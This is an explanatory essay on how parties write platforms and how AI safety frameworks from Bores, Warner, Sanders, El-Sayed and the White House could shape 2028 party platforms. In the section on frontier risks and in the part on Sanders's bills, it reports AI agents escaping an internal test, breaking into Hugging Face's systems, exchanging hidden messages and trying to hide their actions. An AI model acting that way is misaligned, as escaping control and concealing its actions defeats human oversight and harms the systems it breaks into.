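# AI safety frameworks and party platforms: how a political party can set out a comprehensive AI policy

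## What a party platform is and what an AI safety framework contains

A party platform is the statement of policy on which a political party asks for votes. Britain and many other countries call it a manifesto. An AI safety framework, in politics, is a published outline of what a candidate, a legislator, a government or a campaigning organisation wants done about the dangers of artificial intelligence. It has no legal force. In the United States these outlines multiplied during 2025 and 2026. Many start with the risk that powerful AI systems could do very great harm, then cover jobs, children and the electricity that data centres use. Some backers want a national party to adopt their framework in full.

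### How a party adopts a platform

American parties adopt a new platform every four years, at the convention that nominates their presidential candidate. The Democratic National Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Platform and the Convention Platform Committee*, written for the 2012 convention, uses "plank" for each subject in the platform; people also use the word for a single commitment. The Democrats adopted the first party platform in 1840. It had fewer than 1,000 words, while their 2008 platform had about 25,000.

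On paper the procedure is fairly open. A drafting committee of fifteen people writes a first draft and passes it to a platform committee, which had 186 members in 2012. The states fill most of those seats, and each state divides its share among the presidential candidates according to the results of its primary or caucus. Anyone may send in written testimony. The committee goes through the draft plank by plank and can amend it by majority vote. An amendment that fails can still go to the convention floor as a "minority report", where the delegates vote on it, if members with a quarter of the committee's votes support it. So a faction that wanted a pause (a halt to the development of more capable AI models) could force a public vote on it without winning over the committee, but it would need a candidate who had done well enough in the primaries to give it a quarter of the committee's votes.

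The political scientist Hershey (2024) explains in *What is a party platform?* that, in practice, a first-term president's White House directs the drafting for the president's party, while the other party's nominee and closest advisers direct theirs. Nearly everyone who testifies at the hearings leads an interest group. In 2024 the Republicans held no hearings, and their committee met in private to write a platform under Donald Trump's guidance. Neither of Hershey's cases quite fits the Republicans in 2028, because they will hold the White House with a president who cannot run again.

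Once the convention has voted on the platform, the party cannot make anyone follow it. Voters choose the candidates in primary elections, so party leaders cannot expel a nominee who rejects a plank. Hershey gives the example of Phil Gramm, a Texas Democrat elected to the House of Representatives in 1978. After Gramm sided with President Reagan, his Democratic colleagues removed him from the Budget Committee. He then ran for the same seat as a Republican and won. Hershey still thinks platforms are worth reading because a party's strongest factions write their goals into them.

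According to *What is a manifesto?*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the Labour and Liberal Democrat constitutions require committees of party members to take part in the manifesto process, while the Conservative constitution sets out no procedure. Labour's process ends with the "Clause V" meeting of the party's senior parliamentarians, its national executive, trade union representatives and the Scottish and Welsh leaders. In LabourList's *Labour Party manifesto 2024* (2024), a veteran of three such meetings recalled that people handed in their phones, received numbered copies of the draft, argued through it section by section and then voted. The 2015 meeting felt like a formality after five years of policy work, but members moved many amendments in 2017, after a snap election was called.

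A British government has no statutory duty to carry out its manifesto either, and a party may give up parts of it to form a coalition, as the Liberal Democrats did in 2010 with their pledge to scrap university tuition fees. But under the Salisbury convention, the unelected House of Lords does not vote down a bill that the winning party promised in its manifesto. The US Senate has no similar convention for bills promised in a party platform.

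### Four documents called frameworks

The word "framework" is less settled than "platform", and people apply it to at least four quite different things.

A candidate's plan is a promise about what one person would do if elected. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, published one in February 2026 that covered the testing of powerful models, children's safety, data centres and jobs, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

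A legislator's package consists of bills that Congress could in principle pass as they stand. *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) describes the "AI accountability agenda" that Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, unveiled in July 2026, with bills on data centres, biased algorithms, chatbots and workplace surveillance. Legislators also publish looser documents. The framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released that October set out principles for Congress to follow, including a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

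Governments issue policy outlines, such as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has seven parts and consists almost entirely of sentences beginning "Congress should". One of its main requests is for a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counted more than two dozen recommendations in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), its review of the framework, and found no detail on how to turn them into legislation.

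AI developers also write their own rules for testing and releasing their models. OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind calls its rules the Frontier Safety Framework, and these names cause much of the confusion. OpenAI's document defines levels of dangerous ability, in biology and hacking for instance, and the safeguards the company is supposed to have in place when a model reaches them. The company can change these rules itself. "Company safety policy" is a plainer name for such a document and distinguishes it from what politicians publish.

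### Frontier models and the dangers behind the word "safety"

Much of the safety debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software, answer a question about chemistry or carry out a long task on a computer. A model that was at the frontier two years ago probably no longer is, so a law has to define the term by some measure, such as the amount of computing power used to train the model.

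The first worry is misuse. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament, notes that AI makes it quicker and easier for anyone to launch a large-scale cyberattack, and that it could help someone develop a biological weapon such as an engineered virus. In both cases the model supplies skill the attacker lacks. Developers add filters that block dangerous requests, but these do not always work.

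Loss of control is possible because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line; they train it on vast amounts of data and cannot be sure of everything it will do. This uncertainty matters more when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own to reach a goal. Rough reports that in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test, got onto the internet, broke into the systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, announced a break-out by its own models at about the same time. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but nobody had told the agents to act this way, and their behaviour was a small-scale example of what safety researchers had been warning about.

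The larger fear is of superintelligence, AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. Some argue that if such a system did not share human values, people might be unable to stop it, and it could threaten humanity's existence. Rough reports that people still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible or would be uncontrollable, and more generally about which AI risks are likely and what to do about them.

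### How jobs, children and energy joined the list

Politicians have combined separate subjects in their AI policies from early on, although an argument about engineered viruses does not by itself lead to a promise about electricity bills. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, put national security and workers' job losses under a single heading, "Security", in Senate Democrats' *SAFE Innovation Framework*.

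By 2026, everyday subjects often came first. The White House opened its outline with children, asking Congress to require age assurance (ways for a service to establish or estimate a user's age) and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It then asked that households not pay more for electricity because of new data centres, and later covered worker training. Its one recommendation on frontier models was that national security agencies should have the technical capacity to understand them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, summed up the programme as "5 Cs" (child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness), which do not include catastrophic risk.

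The mixture arises partly because most voters meet AI through their children, their work or a building site. Candidates were already appealing to parents' worries about screen time and mental health in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, had just issued a plan to ban mobile phones in classrooms and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. About seven in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they expected AI to cause job losses over the next 20 years, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026).

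People seem to be directing their other worries about AI at data centres. Bores told Colvin that data centres were "the first time that AI is meeting democracy", and that people were "channeling all of their concerns" into fighting them. That is plausible, since a town can refuse a building permit but has no say over how a company trains a model. A candidate can therefore campaign on AI without mentioning safety. Colvin found that at a rally in New York that September, a crowd cheered the Democratic House candidate Cait Conley for vowing to ban data centres, and no one spoke directly about the wider technology or its risks.

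Possible presidential candidates show the same tilt. In *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, Mills and Curi (2026) report on a study of 21 possible Democratic contenders, whose mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October. Their press releases mentioned data centres and school phone bans most often. The study was done for Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation, and a count of mentions is weak evidence of what any of them would do.

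Still, these subjects are connected. The data centres that worry ratepayers also train and run frontier models, and a chatbot that a teenager confides in may run on one of those models. A party that regulates the developers will affect several of these subjects, even if it doesn't intend to.

### From the Schumer framework to the 2028 platforms

Schumer's framework appeared in June 2023. Both American parties adopted platforms the following summer, but McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in that election. In Britain, Labour's manifesto of June 2024 did promise "binding regulation" of the companies building the most powerful models. Bores's and McMorrow's plans followed in February 2026, the White House outline in March, and Markey's bills in July. Bores lost his primary that summer after AI companies spent millions against him.

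On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that some people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Other insiders had left over safety before, but this time Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

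At least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, replied to Coxon within a day with calls for legislation, according to a tally cited in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the House, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two AI safety bills the next day, and on 18 September he ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches" for shutting systems down.

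Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs". But Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee in Michigan's Senate race, called for a slowdown, as did his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed.

Congress acted slowly despite the press releases. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a safety bill with sponsors from both parties was already close to introduction. By mid-September, Sanders and the Republican senators John Kennedy and Josh Hawley had competing proposals, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. At the end of the month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds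 us all’* (2026).

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*), a result that St. George (2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*) described as sweeping. Ten days later Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that had spent $6.5 million on candidates who favoured regulation, announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI (ABC News, 2026, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*).

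Some Democrats do not want to wait for the presidential race. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts argues that the next president will inherit whatever Congress builds, or fails to build, in the next two years (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so the new majorities cannot make law on their own. The parties' platform committees normally work in the spring and summer before the conventions, which will next be held in 2028.

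## The case for mandatory safety rules within a broad programme

Many Democrats and some Republicans now want companies to keep developing AI, but under legally enforced rules. The fullest version of this position adds the political claim that the public will trust the technology only if the same programme also deals with work, children and power bills. Alex Bores's plan of February 2026 is a good example, because it covers all these subjects and came from a candidate who had put AI safety at the centre of his campaign.

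### Why the rules should bind, and why the programme should be broad

Bores places himself between two camps, which he described in Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* as one on the right eager to "let it rip" and one on the left hoping to "put the genie back in the bottle". He thought most Americans wanted guardrails but did not know which policies would provide them. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut made a similar case more bluntly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Beeton, Murphy said AI companies were "in a blind race to build a death machine first" and that a regulatory system could solve this while letting the research continue.

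The argument for mandatory safety rules is mostly about competition. A company that holds a model back for more tests can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and it can rewrite its own safety policy when that becomes inconvenient. A law that covers every large developer removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Companies have also changed their minds about regulation. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate committee for regulation in May 2023, but told another committee two years later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

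The case for a broad programme is partly tactical. Gioino compares AI with gun control, where close to 90% of Americans in both parties support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. A small group with a lot at stake can defeat a large majority that cares only a little. Bores's experience in New York suggests that a broad coalition is one remedy. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier models, which needed a coalition of 55 organisations with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. A parents' group has little reason to lobby for frontier model testing alone, but it might support testing as part of a programme that also protects children.

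Fairness is another reason to treat the subjects together. Federal tax breaks already help companies build data centres. *A Framework for America’s AI Future*, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published in July 2026, argues that a government that subsidises this equipment should also support the workers and communities who have to adjust. Bores instead draws a comparison with insurance. He said in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) that people insure their houses against fire without expecting one, and that AI companies openly say they aim to replace all human labour. On this view, a government can prepare for mass unemployment even if it thinks it unlikely.

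The claim about public trust is harder to support. In a February and March 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Gioino, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. Bores puts the share who want more regulation at 80%. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on the day of the midterm elections, in which 42% of registered voters considered limiting data centre construction very important or the most important issue. These polls show that many people want rules, but any claim that they would trust AI more once a programme like this became law is a guess.

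A broad programme is also harder to pass. Axios points out that Congress has struggled for more than a decade to agree on a national privacy law, which is part of Bores's plan. In a single bill, disagreement over privacy could block safety testing too. Bores seems to have anticipated this, since he told Quartz before publishing the plan that he preferred a piecemeal approach to one giant bill. Separate bills lower that risk, but they also weaken the coalition, because a group that joined for children's safety can leave once the children's bill passes.

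### The eight parts of the Bores plan

A blogger's summary, *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), sets out the eight parts in order. Axios and NBC News Clone's *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war* add details about what Bores wants from companies and government.

| Part | What companies would do | What government would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Children and students | Verify ages, obtain parents' consent, let parents see their children's exchanges with AI, and scan for signs of self-harm | Ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material; set guidelines for AI in schools; teach children about AI |
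| 2. Personal data | Stop selling personal data; disclose what they collect, what they train on, and when a person is dealing with AI | Pass a national privacy law |
| 3. Deepfakes | Attach data showing where an image, video or recording came from and how someone edited it | Set the technical standards; penalise people who make and spread malicious fakes |
| 4. Data centres | Pay for upgrades to the electricity grid | Block rate rises for residents; speed up projects that use clean energy; monitor water use; close property tax loopholes |
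| 5. Workers | Report job changes due to AI; never let AI alone decide whom to hire or fire; pay a tax towards an AI dividend (a payment to the public) | Fund retraining; give tax incentives for teaching workers new skills; for a transitional period, hold AI to the licensing rules that apply to humans |
| 6. Frontier models | Submit to independent safety testing; report cybersecurity incidents | Hold someone accountable when an AI system causes demonstrable harm; limit its own use of foreign AI tools; pursue diplomacy on AI |
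| 7. Government capacity | Tell regulators in confidence what their models can do | Fund CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models; hire experts; plan for catastrophes |
| 8. Competitiveness | No new duties | Pay for academic research; support safe and useful applications; control strategic exports; agree safety standards with allies |

The sixth part, on frontier models, comes after the everyday subjects and would create a national version of the RAISE Act. It depends heavily on the seventh part. An outside tester's report that a model helps people break into computer networks achieves little unless somebody in government can understand it and knows what to do next. Bores told NBC that the Defense Department holds war games and that governments plan for natural disasters, but that nobody has given enough thought to the different futures AI might bring.

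The fourth and eighth parts distinguish Bores from those who want to stop the industry. A developer that uses renewable energy and pays for the grid would get its data centre approved faster. Bores also wants public money for research and for beneficial uses of AI.

None of this satisfied Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) funded partly by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Its strategist Josh Vlasto told NBC that the original RAISE Act was an example of the uninformed and bureaucratic state laws that slow American progress and help China. The group says it wants a single national framework. Bores replied that he was proposing one, and that the group opposed "any standard whatsoever" and mentioned a federal standard only to justify overriding the states. His reply doesn't address Vlasto's point about China,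 since an American rule would not slow a Chinese laboratory. The plan's export controls and agreements with allies partly address it.

Another objection is that regulation suits the biggest companies. According to Stokel-Walker, Vice President JD Vance worries that they are using it to keep out smaller rivals, and has said that their appeals for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". Bores aims several of the most expensive duties, including the dividend tax, the reports on jobs and the confidential disclosures, at large companies. Age verification could still be a burden for a small firm that makes a chatbot.

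When Bores published the plan in February, he said AI was advancing so quickly that most of the plan might need reworking, but that he wanted to "put a stake in the ground" anyway. None of its eight parts would limit how fast companies develop more powerful models, but by September he was calling for such a limit. With Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who sponsored the frontier-model laws in their own states, he urged the leading companies to agree to slow development until safety research catches up, with independent checks that each was complying (Senator Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). The call followed new reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The pact would be an agreement among companies with no law behind it, which is odd coming from people who distrust voluntary promises,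 although outside verification would make it stronger than an ordinary pledge.

### Who Decides and the "shared floor"

On 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation, Bores and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027, according to Gioino. Leading the Future had spent more than $7.6 million against Bores in a single primary, and he said he lacked the resources to outspend it. He plans instead to work through organisations already active in 11 battleground states.

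Bores wants to bring together the AI advocacy groups that Democrats already trust and help each build its own agenda instead of handing it one. He hopes this will produce "a shared floor of an agenda". He argues that time is short. He says most voters have an "answer key" in their heads for questions about Medicare or the Green New Deal, but on AI the questions themselves are not yet settled.

Mandatory minimum safety rules suit a party with this many disagreements, because a union and an environmental group can both accept them and still argue about anything stricter. The danger is that they agree only on a very weak minimum, such as a duty to publish a safety policy. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had been in touch since his primary, and 16 members of Congress in the week after Coxon resigned. All were Democrats, though he said he would talk to anyone. This is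 his own count, and a politician who asks for a briefing has not promised anything, but it suggests that some contenders had not yet worked out what they thought.

### Warner's framework: six bills in four parts

Warner's framework covers much of the same ground in a different form. Warner lists one or two bills under each of four headings (infrastructure, consumers, workers and national security) and summarises what each bill would require and which agency would carry it out.

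The infrastructure bill would make data centres disclose their electricity and water use. It would also restrict bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets a company deduct much of the cost of new equipment at once instead of over many years. Only data centres with a gold or platinum rating under LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings, would keep it.

One of the two consumer bills deals with AI agents that shop, book travel or manage email for their users. Such an agent would owe its user a duty of loyalty and could use the user's data only in limited ways. Large online platforms would have to give approved agents access, so that a start-up's agent could compete with one from a big technology company. Bores's eight parts do not cover this kind of competition.

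The other consumer bill concerns sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. Developers could voluntarily submit their models to a federal test, but government agencies could not buy a model that was untested or had failed, and would have to remove any they already had. This would give companies a strong commercial reason to take the test.

Warner proposes a temporary retraining fund for workers, run by a board with seats split equally between employers, unions and government. Another bill would support faster doctoral programmes in science and technology. The national security bill contains the most demanding rule in the package, which would require every frontier model to be tested before release. The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and codes, would lead the testing.

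Withdrawing bonus depreciation from the equipment inside AI data centres for five years would pay for the worker fund. But the infrastructure bill offers the same tax break as a reward for green building. If Congress passed both bills as summarised, the reward would be worth much less during those five years. Problems like this are easier to find in Warner's document than in Bores's, because Warner had to name the tax provision and say how long the change would last.

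Bores and Warner agree on much but differ in emphasis. Both want compulsory testing of frontier models, action against AI-generated child abuse images, and some help for workers at the industry's expense. Both would let data centres go ahead on conditions. Warner treats testing chiefly as a defence against hacking and gives the job to an intelligence agency, while Bores wants independent testers and a stronger civilian centre. Bores would make companies report cybersecurity incidents; Warner's incident database would rely on voluntary reports. Bores also wants age checks and access for parents, which Warner's package leaves out. Bores would pay people a dividend, whereas Warner would spend the money on training and helping employers keep their staff.

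### Moderates and the House commission

The New Democrat Coalition, a group of business-friendly Democrats in the House, published a more industry-friendly agenda in July 2025, before any of these documents. Moderate, business-friendly Democrats can still support binding rules, and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey is an example. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*, he says that "Voluntary standards won't do the trick" and asks for safe models, protection against deepfakes and help for workers. He also describes a "Cold War-era-style race with China" that America must win, and wants rules that let American companies lead. Bores and Warner worry about China too, but the race is a large part of Gottheimer's reason for wanting clear rules.

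House Democrats also chose Gottheimer to help write a common position. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader, announced a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December 2025, with Gottheimer, Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science and commerce committees, joined them ex officio (Rep. Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). The commission's tasks were to write the party's legislative agenda on AI, educate other House Democrats, and hold briefings with industry, academics and civil society (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

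In its first half-year, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's clearest public act was to reject a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the draft in June 2026. The commission's co-chairs said the same day that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (*House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also opposed the override, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

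Lieu told Roll Call that the commission did not speak for the party's leaders or the other House Democrats. He promised a framework for Jeffries "by the end of the year", ready for a Democratic majority. In mid-September Jeffries still described the commission's purpose as "an aggressive framework", according to *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026). Goldstein also found that the commission's members had received outsized support from donors linked to AI.

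By then, other House Democrats had become impatient. Stan (2026) reports in *Action, not vacation* that 107 of them, about half the caucus, asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. This was easy to demand of a Speaker from the other party. From January, the Democrats will control the timetable and will need legislation to vote on.

### Whether the 2028 contenders share one position

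In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. Only one answered directly, and none backed the halt (Axios, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). About half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not reply. Almost nobody criticised Sanders. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, guessed that the possible candidates were waiting for the midterm results.

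Beeton records that several contenders called for federal regulation within a day of Coxon's resignation. They had been setting out their conditions for data centres since earlier in the year, when Otterbein and Thompson, in *Axios 2028*, found several governors making similar demands of developers.

| Contender | On powerful AI models | On data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Her office declined to comment on a halt | Leads the House bill for a moratorium (a temporary ban on building) |
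| Ro Khanna | A federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin |
| Pete Buttigieg | AI "poses a threat to humanity"; federal regulation like that for nuclear energy or aviation | No reply in August |
| Gavin Newsom | Signed state laws on independent assessment and audits | No reply in August |
| JB Pritzker | Immediate action by industry and Washington | Revoked tax breaks in Illinois |
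| Mark Kelly | Called for legislation after Coxon resigned | None "in communities that don't want them" |
| Chris Van Hollen | Called for legislation after Coxon resigned | Should cover their own energy costs |
| Rahm Emanuel | "A pause is fine — but then what?" | Technology companies should pay for grid upgrades; faster permits |
| Andy Beshear | – | Pay for all their power and a fair share of tax, and win the community's support |

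No contender in the table defends letting AI companies regulate themselves, and most want data centres to cover their own costs. On powerful models, some contenders now go further than Bores's February plan. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can refuse permission to operate, which is a stronger power than requiring a test and a report. Khanna's certification would work the same way, but most of the others have not said whether they would go that far.

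They split over whether to stop building data centres. In August only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna supported a pause, and Khanna's covered just three states. Many unions that want strict rules on AI at work also want the construction jobs. Massachusetts AFL-CIO leader Chrissy Lynch complained that Newsom's executive order on AI was "just more research", but she also opposed the moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Brent Booker, president of the Laborers' International Union of North America, had taken a similar position in Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025), saying that data centres are coming and the country should make sure that union members build them. Including a moratorium in the platform would lose the party some goodwill among the building trades, while leaving it out would disappoint the activists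 who have made data centres their main cause.

Democrats also disagree about China. Sanders wants to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026), but that is hard to reconcile with Gottheimer's view that the US is in a race with China. Bores's plan accommodates both views by combining export controls with a willingness to reach international agreements. A platform could do the same in a sentence or two, but a president would eventually have to decide how much to offer China in return for its cooperation.

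The contenders' positions also change quickly. Pritzker and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both favoured data centres before turning against them, and Khanna's regional pause was a change from his earlier view. The party could be settling on a position, but its politicians could equally be following the polls, and may then change their positions again before the convention.

Democrats broadly agree on the outline of this programme but have no single policy that a drafting committee could copy. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) expects the choice of Republican allies to matter a great deal. Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to curb the big technology companies and slow AI down, or pragmatic Democrats could join Republicans who want faster adoption. The think tank prefers the pragmatists. Parts of Bores's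 plan would appeal to either alliance, since he would tax and test the large developers while speeding up clean data centres and paying for research. Sanders and his allies want the government to do considerably more.

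## The case for public ownership and a pause

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat elected to the Senate in November 2026, also want safety rules, but they expect rules to fail while a few rival companies own the technology. Both would have the public own half of each large AI company, and both have called for a pause. El-Sayed would also have the public choose most of each company's directors.

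### Why rules might not be enough

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or slow down if a model becomes too dangerous for their safeguards. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of all three and told them to "stand by your words" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). Sanders thinks they have done little to keep the promise. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, when more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

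The promises have had some effect. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in early August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. But OpenAI chose that delay and was free to end it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, also describes a race in which every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Bores and Warner would address this by binding every company to the same rules. Supporters of public ownership can reply that the industry has the money to stop such rules, since it had just helped defeat Bores over a state law that Janssen (2026), in *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*, calls comparatively weak. A director can also vote on a decision beforehand, whereas a regulator tends to learn of it late.

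*First, Do No Harm*, Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign plan, adds the moral argument that the public should own part of what AI companies build, because Americans paid for the research behind the internet and humanity produced the data the companies train on. This argument supports giving the public a share of the money more strongly than it supports letting the public choose company directors.

### What El-Sayed would do

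El-Sayed, a physician, published the plan on 29 June 2026, during a contested primary. It would change who runs the companies in several steps.

Every frontier developer would have to become a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic and OpenAI already have this form, so this requirement alone would change little at either. The bigger change would be to the boards, where half the seats plus one would go to directors elected by the public or appointed by public officials. Those directors could never work for a major technology company afterwards. The plan does not specify who would make the appointments or who could vote.

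Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would then have a fixed period to give up their controlling interests in frontier AI. The plan criticizes Google's stake in Anthropic, Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's in both, but a rule about controlling interests might not cover minority stakes like these. The rule would most affect Google and Meta, which build their models in-house.

The public would own half of the largest companies, as Sanders proposes, and every American would receive a yearly dividend. A separate tax on automation would pay for education and support for people who lose their jobs.

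The safety rules resemble Bores's but go further. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, would evaluate frontier models before release. Sellers of advanced chips would have to know who their buyers are, and AI that helps to build other AI would face the same review as the models it produces. The plan would also require developers to meet "interpretability standards" by being able to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Nobody can yet do this fully for a frontier model, so a strict standard could block every release.

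In June El-Sayed asked for a treaty that included the power to pause dangerous development, but not for an immediate halt. He went further on 11 September, three days after Coxon's resignation. Colvin reports that he told a town hall, "We need to all hit pause," and said he wanted to stop frontier research.

In November he beat the Republican Mike Rogers, according to the Associated Press' *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026). He won a closely fought state with one of the most radical AI programmes in American politics, but that doesn't mean voters endorsed the plan. Rogers had also called for a slowdown and, as Axios found, backed a one-year ban on new data centres, and Democrats did well across the country that night.

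### Sanders's two bills

Sanders has split his programme into two bills. He introduced the ownership bill on 18 June, and a bill to pause AI development followed in September.

The ownership bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that belongs to the state. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI receipts would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity, in shares. The tax would apply to AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so it would reach well beyond frontier model developers. Companies would have 90 days to hand over the shares and 90 days to separate their AI business from their other business.

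Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. They would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public. With exactly half the votes, they could probably block a proposal but not pass one. El-Sayed's majority on the board would remove that limit. He told Janssen that ownership had to go a step further "because we also need some control".

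*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders' office, says the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The office adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true in that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would bear half of any loss in the companies' value, and the dividend would shrink.

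Sanders's bill had no cosponsors in June, although Fortune (2026) noted that President Trump had also proposed a government stake in AI companies. The bill's summary quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of public wealth funds. The industry may find it fairly easy to accept a public fund that receives dividends, but much harder to accept one that can outvote the founders.

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the second bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several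 AI company employees endorsed the bill. One, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome on the present path.

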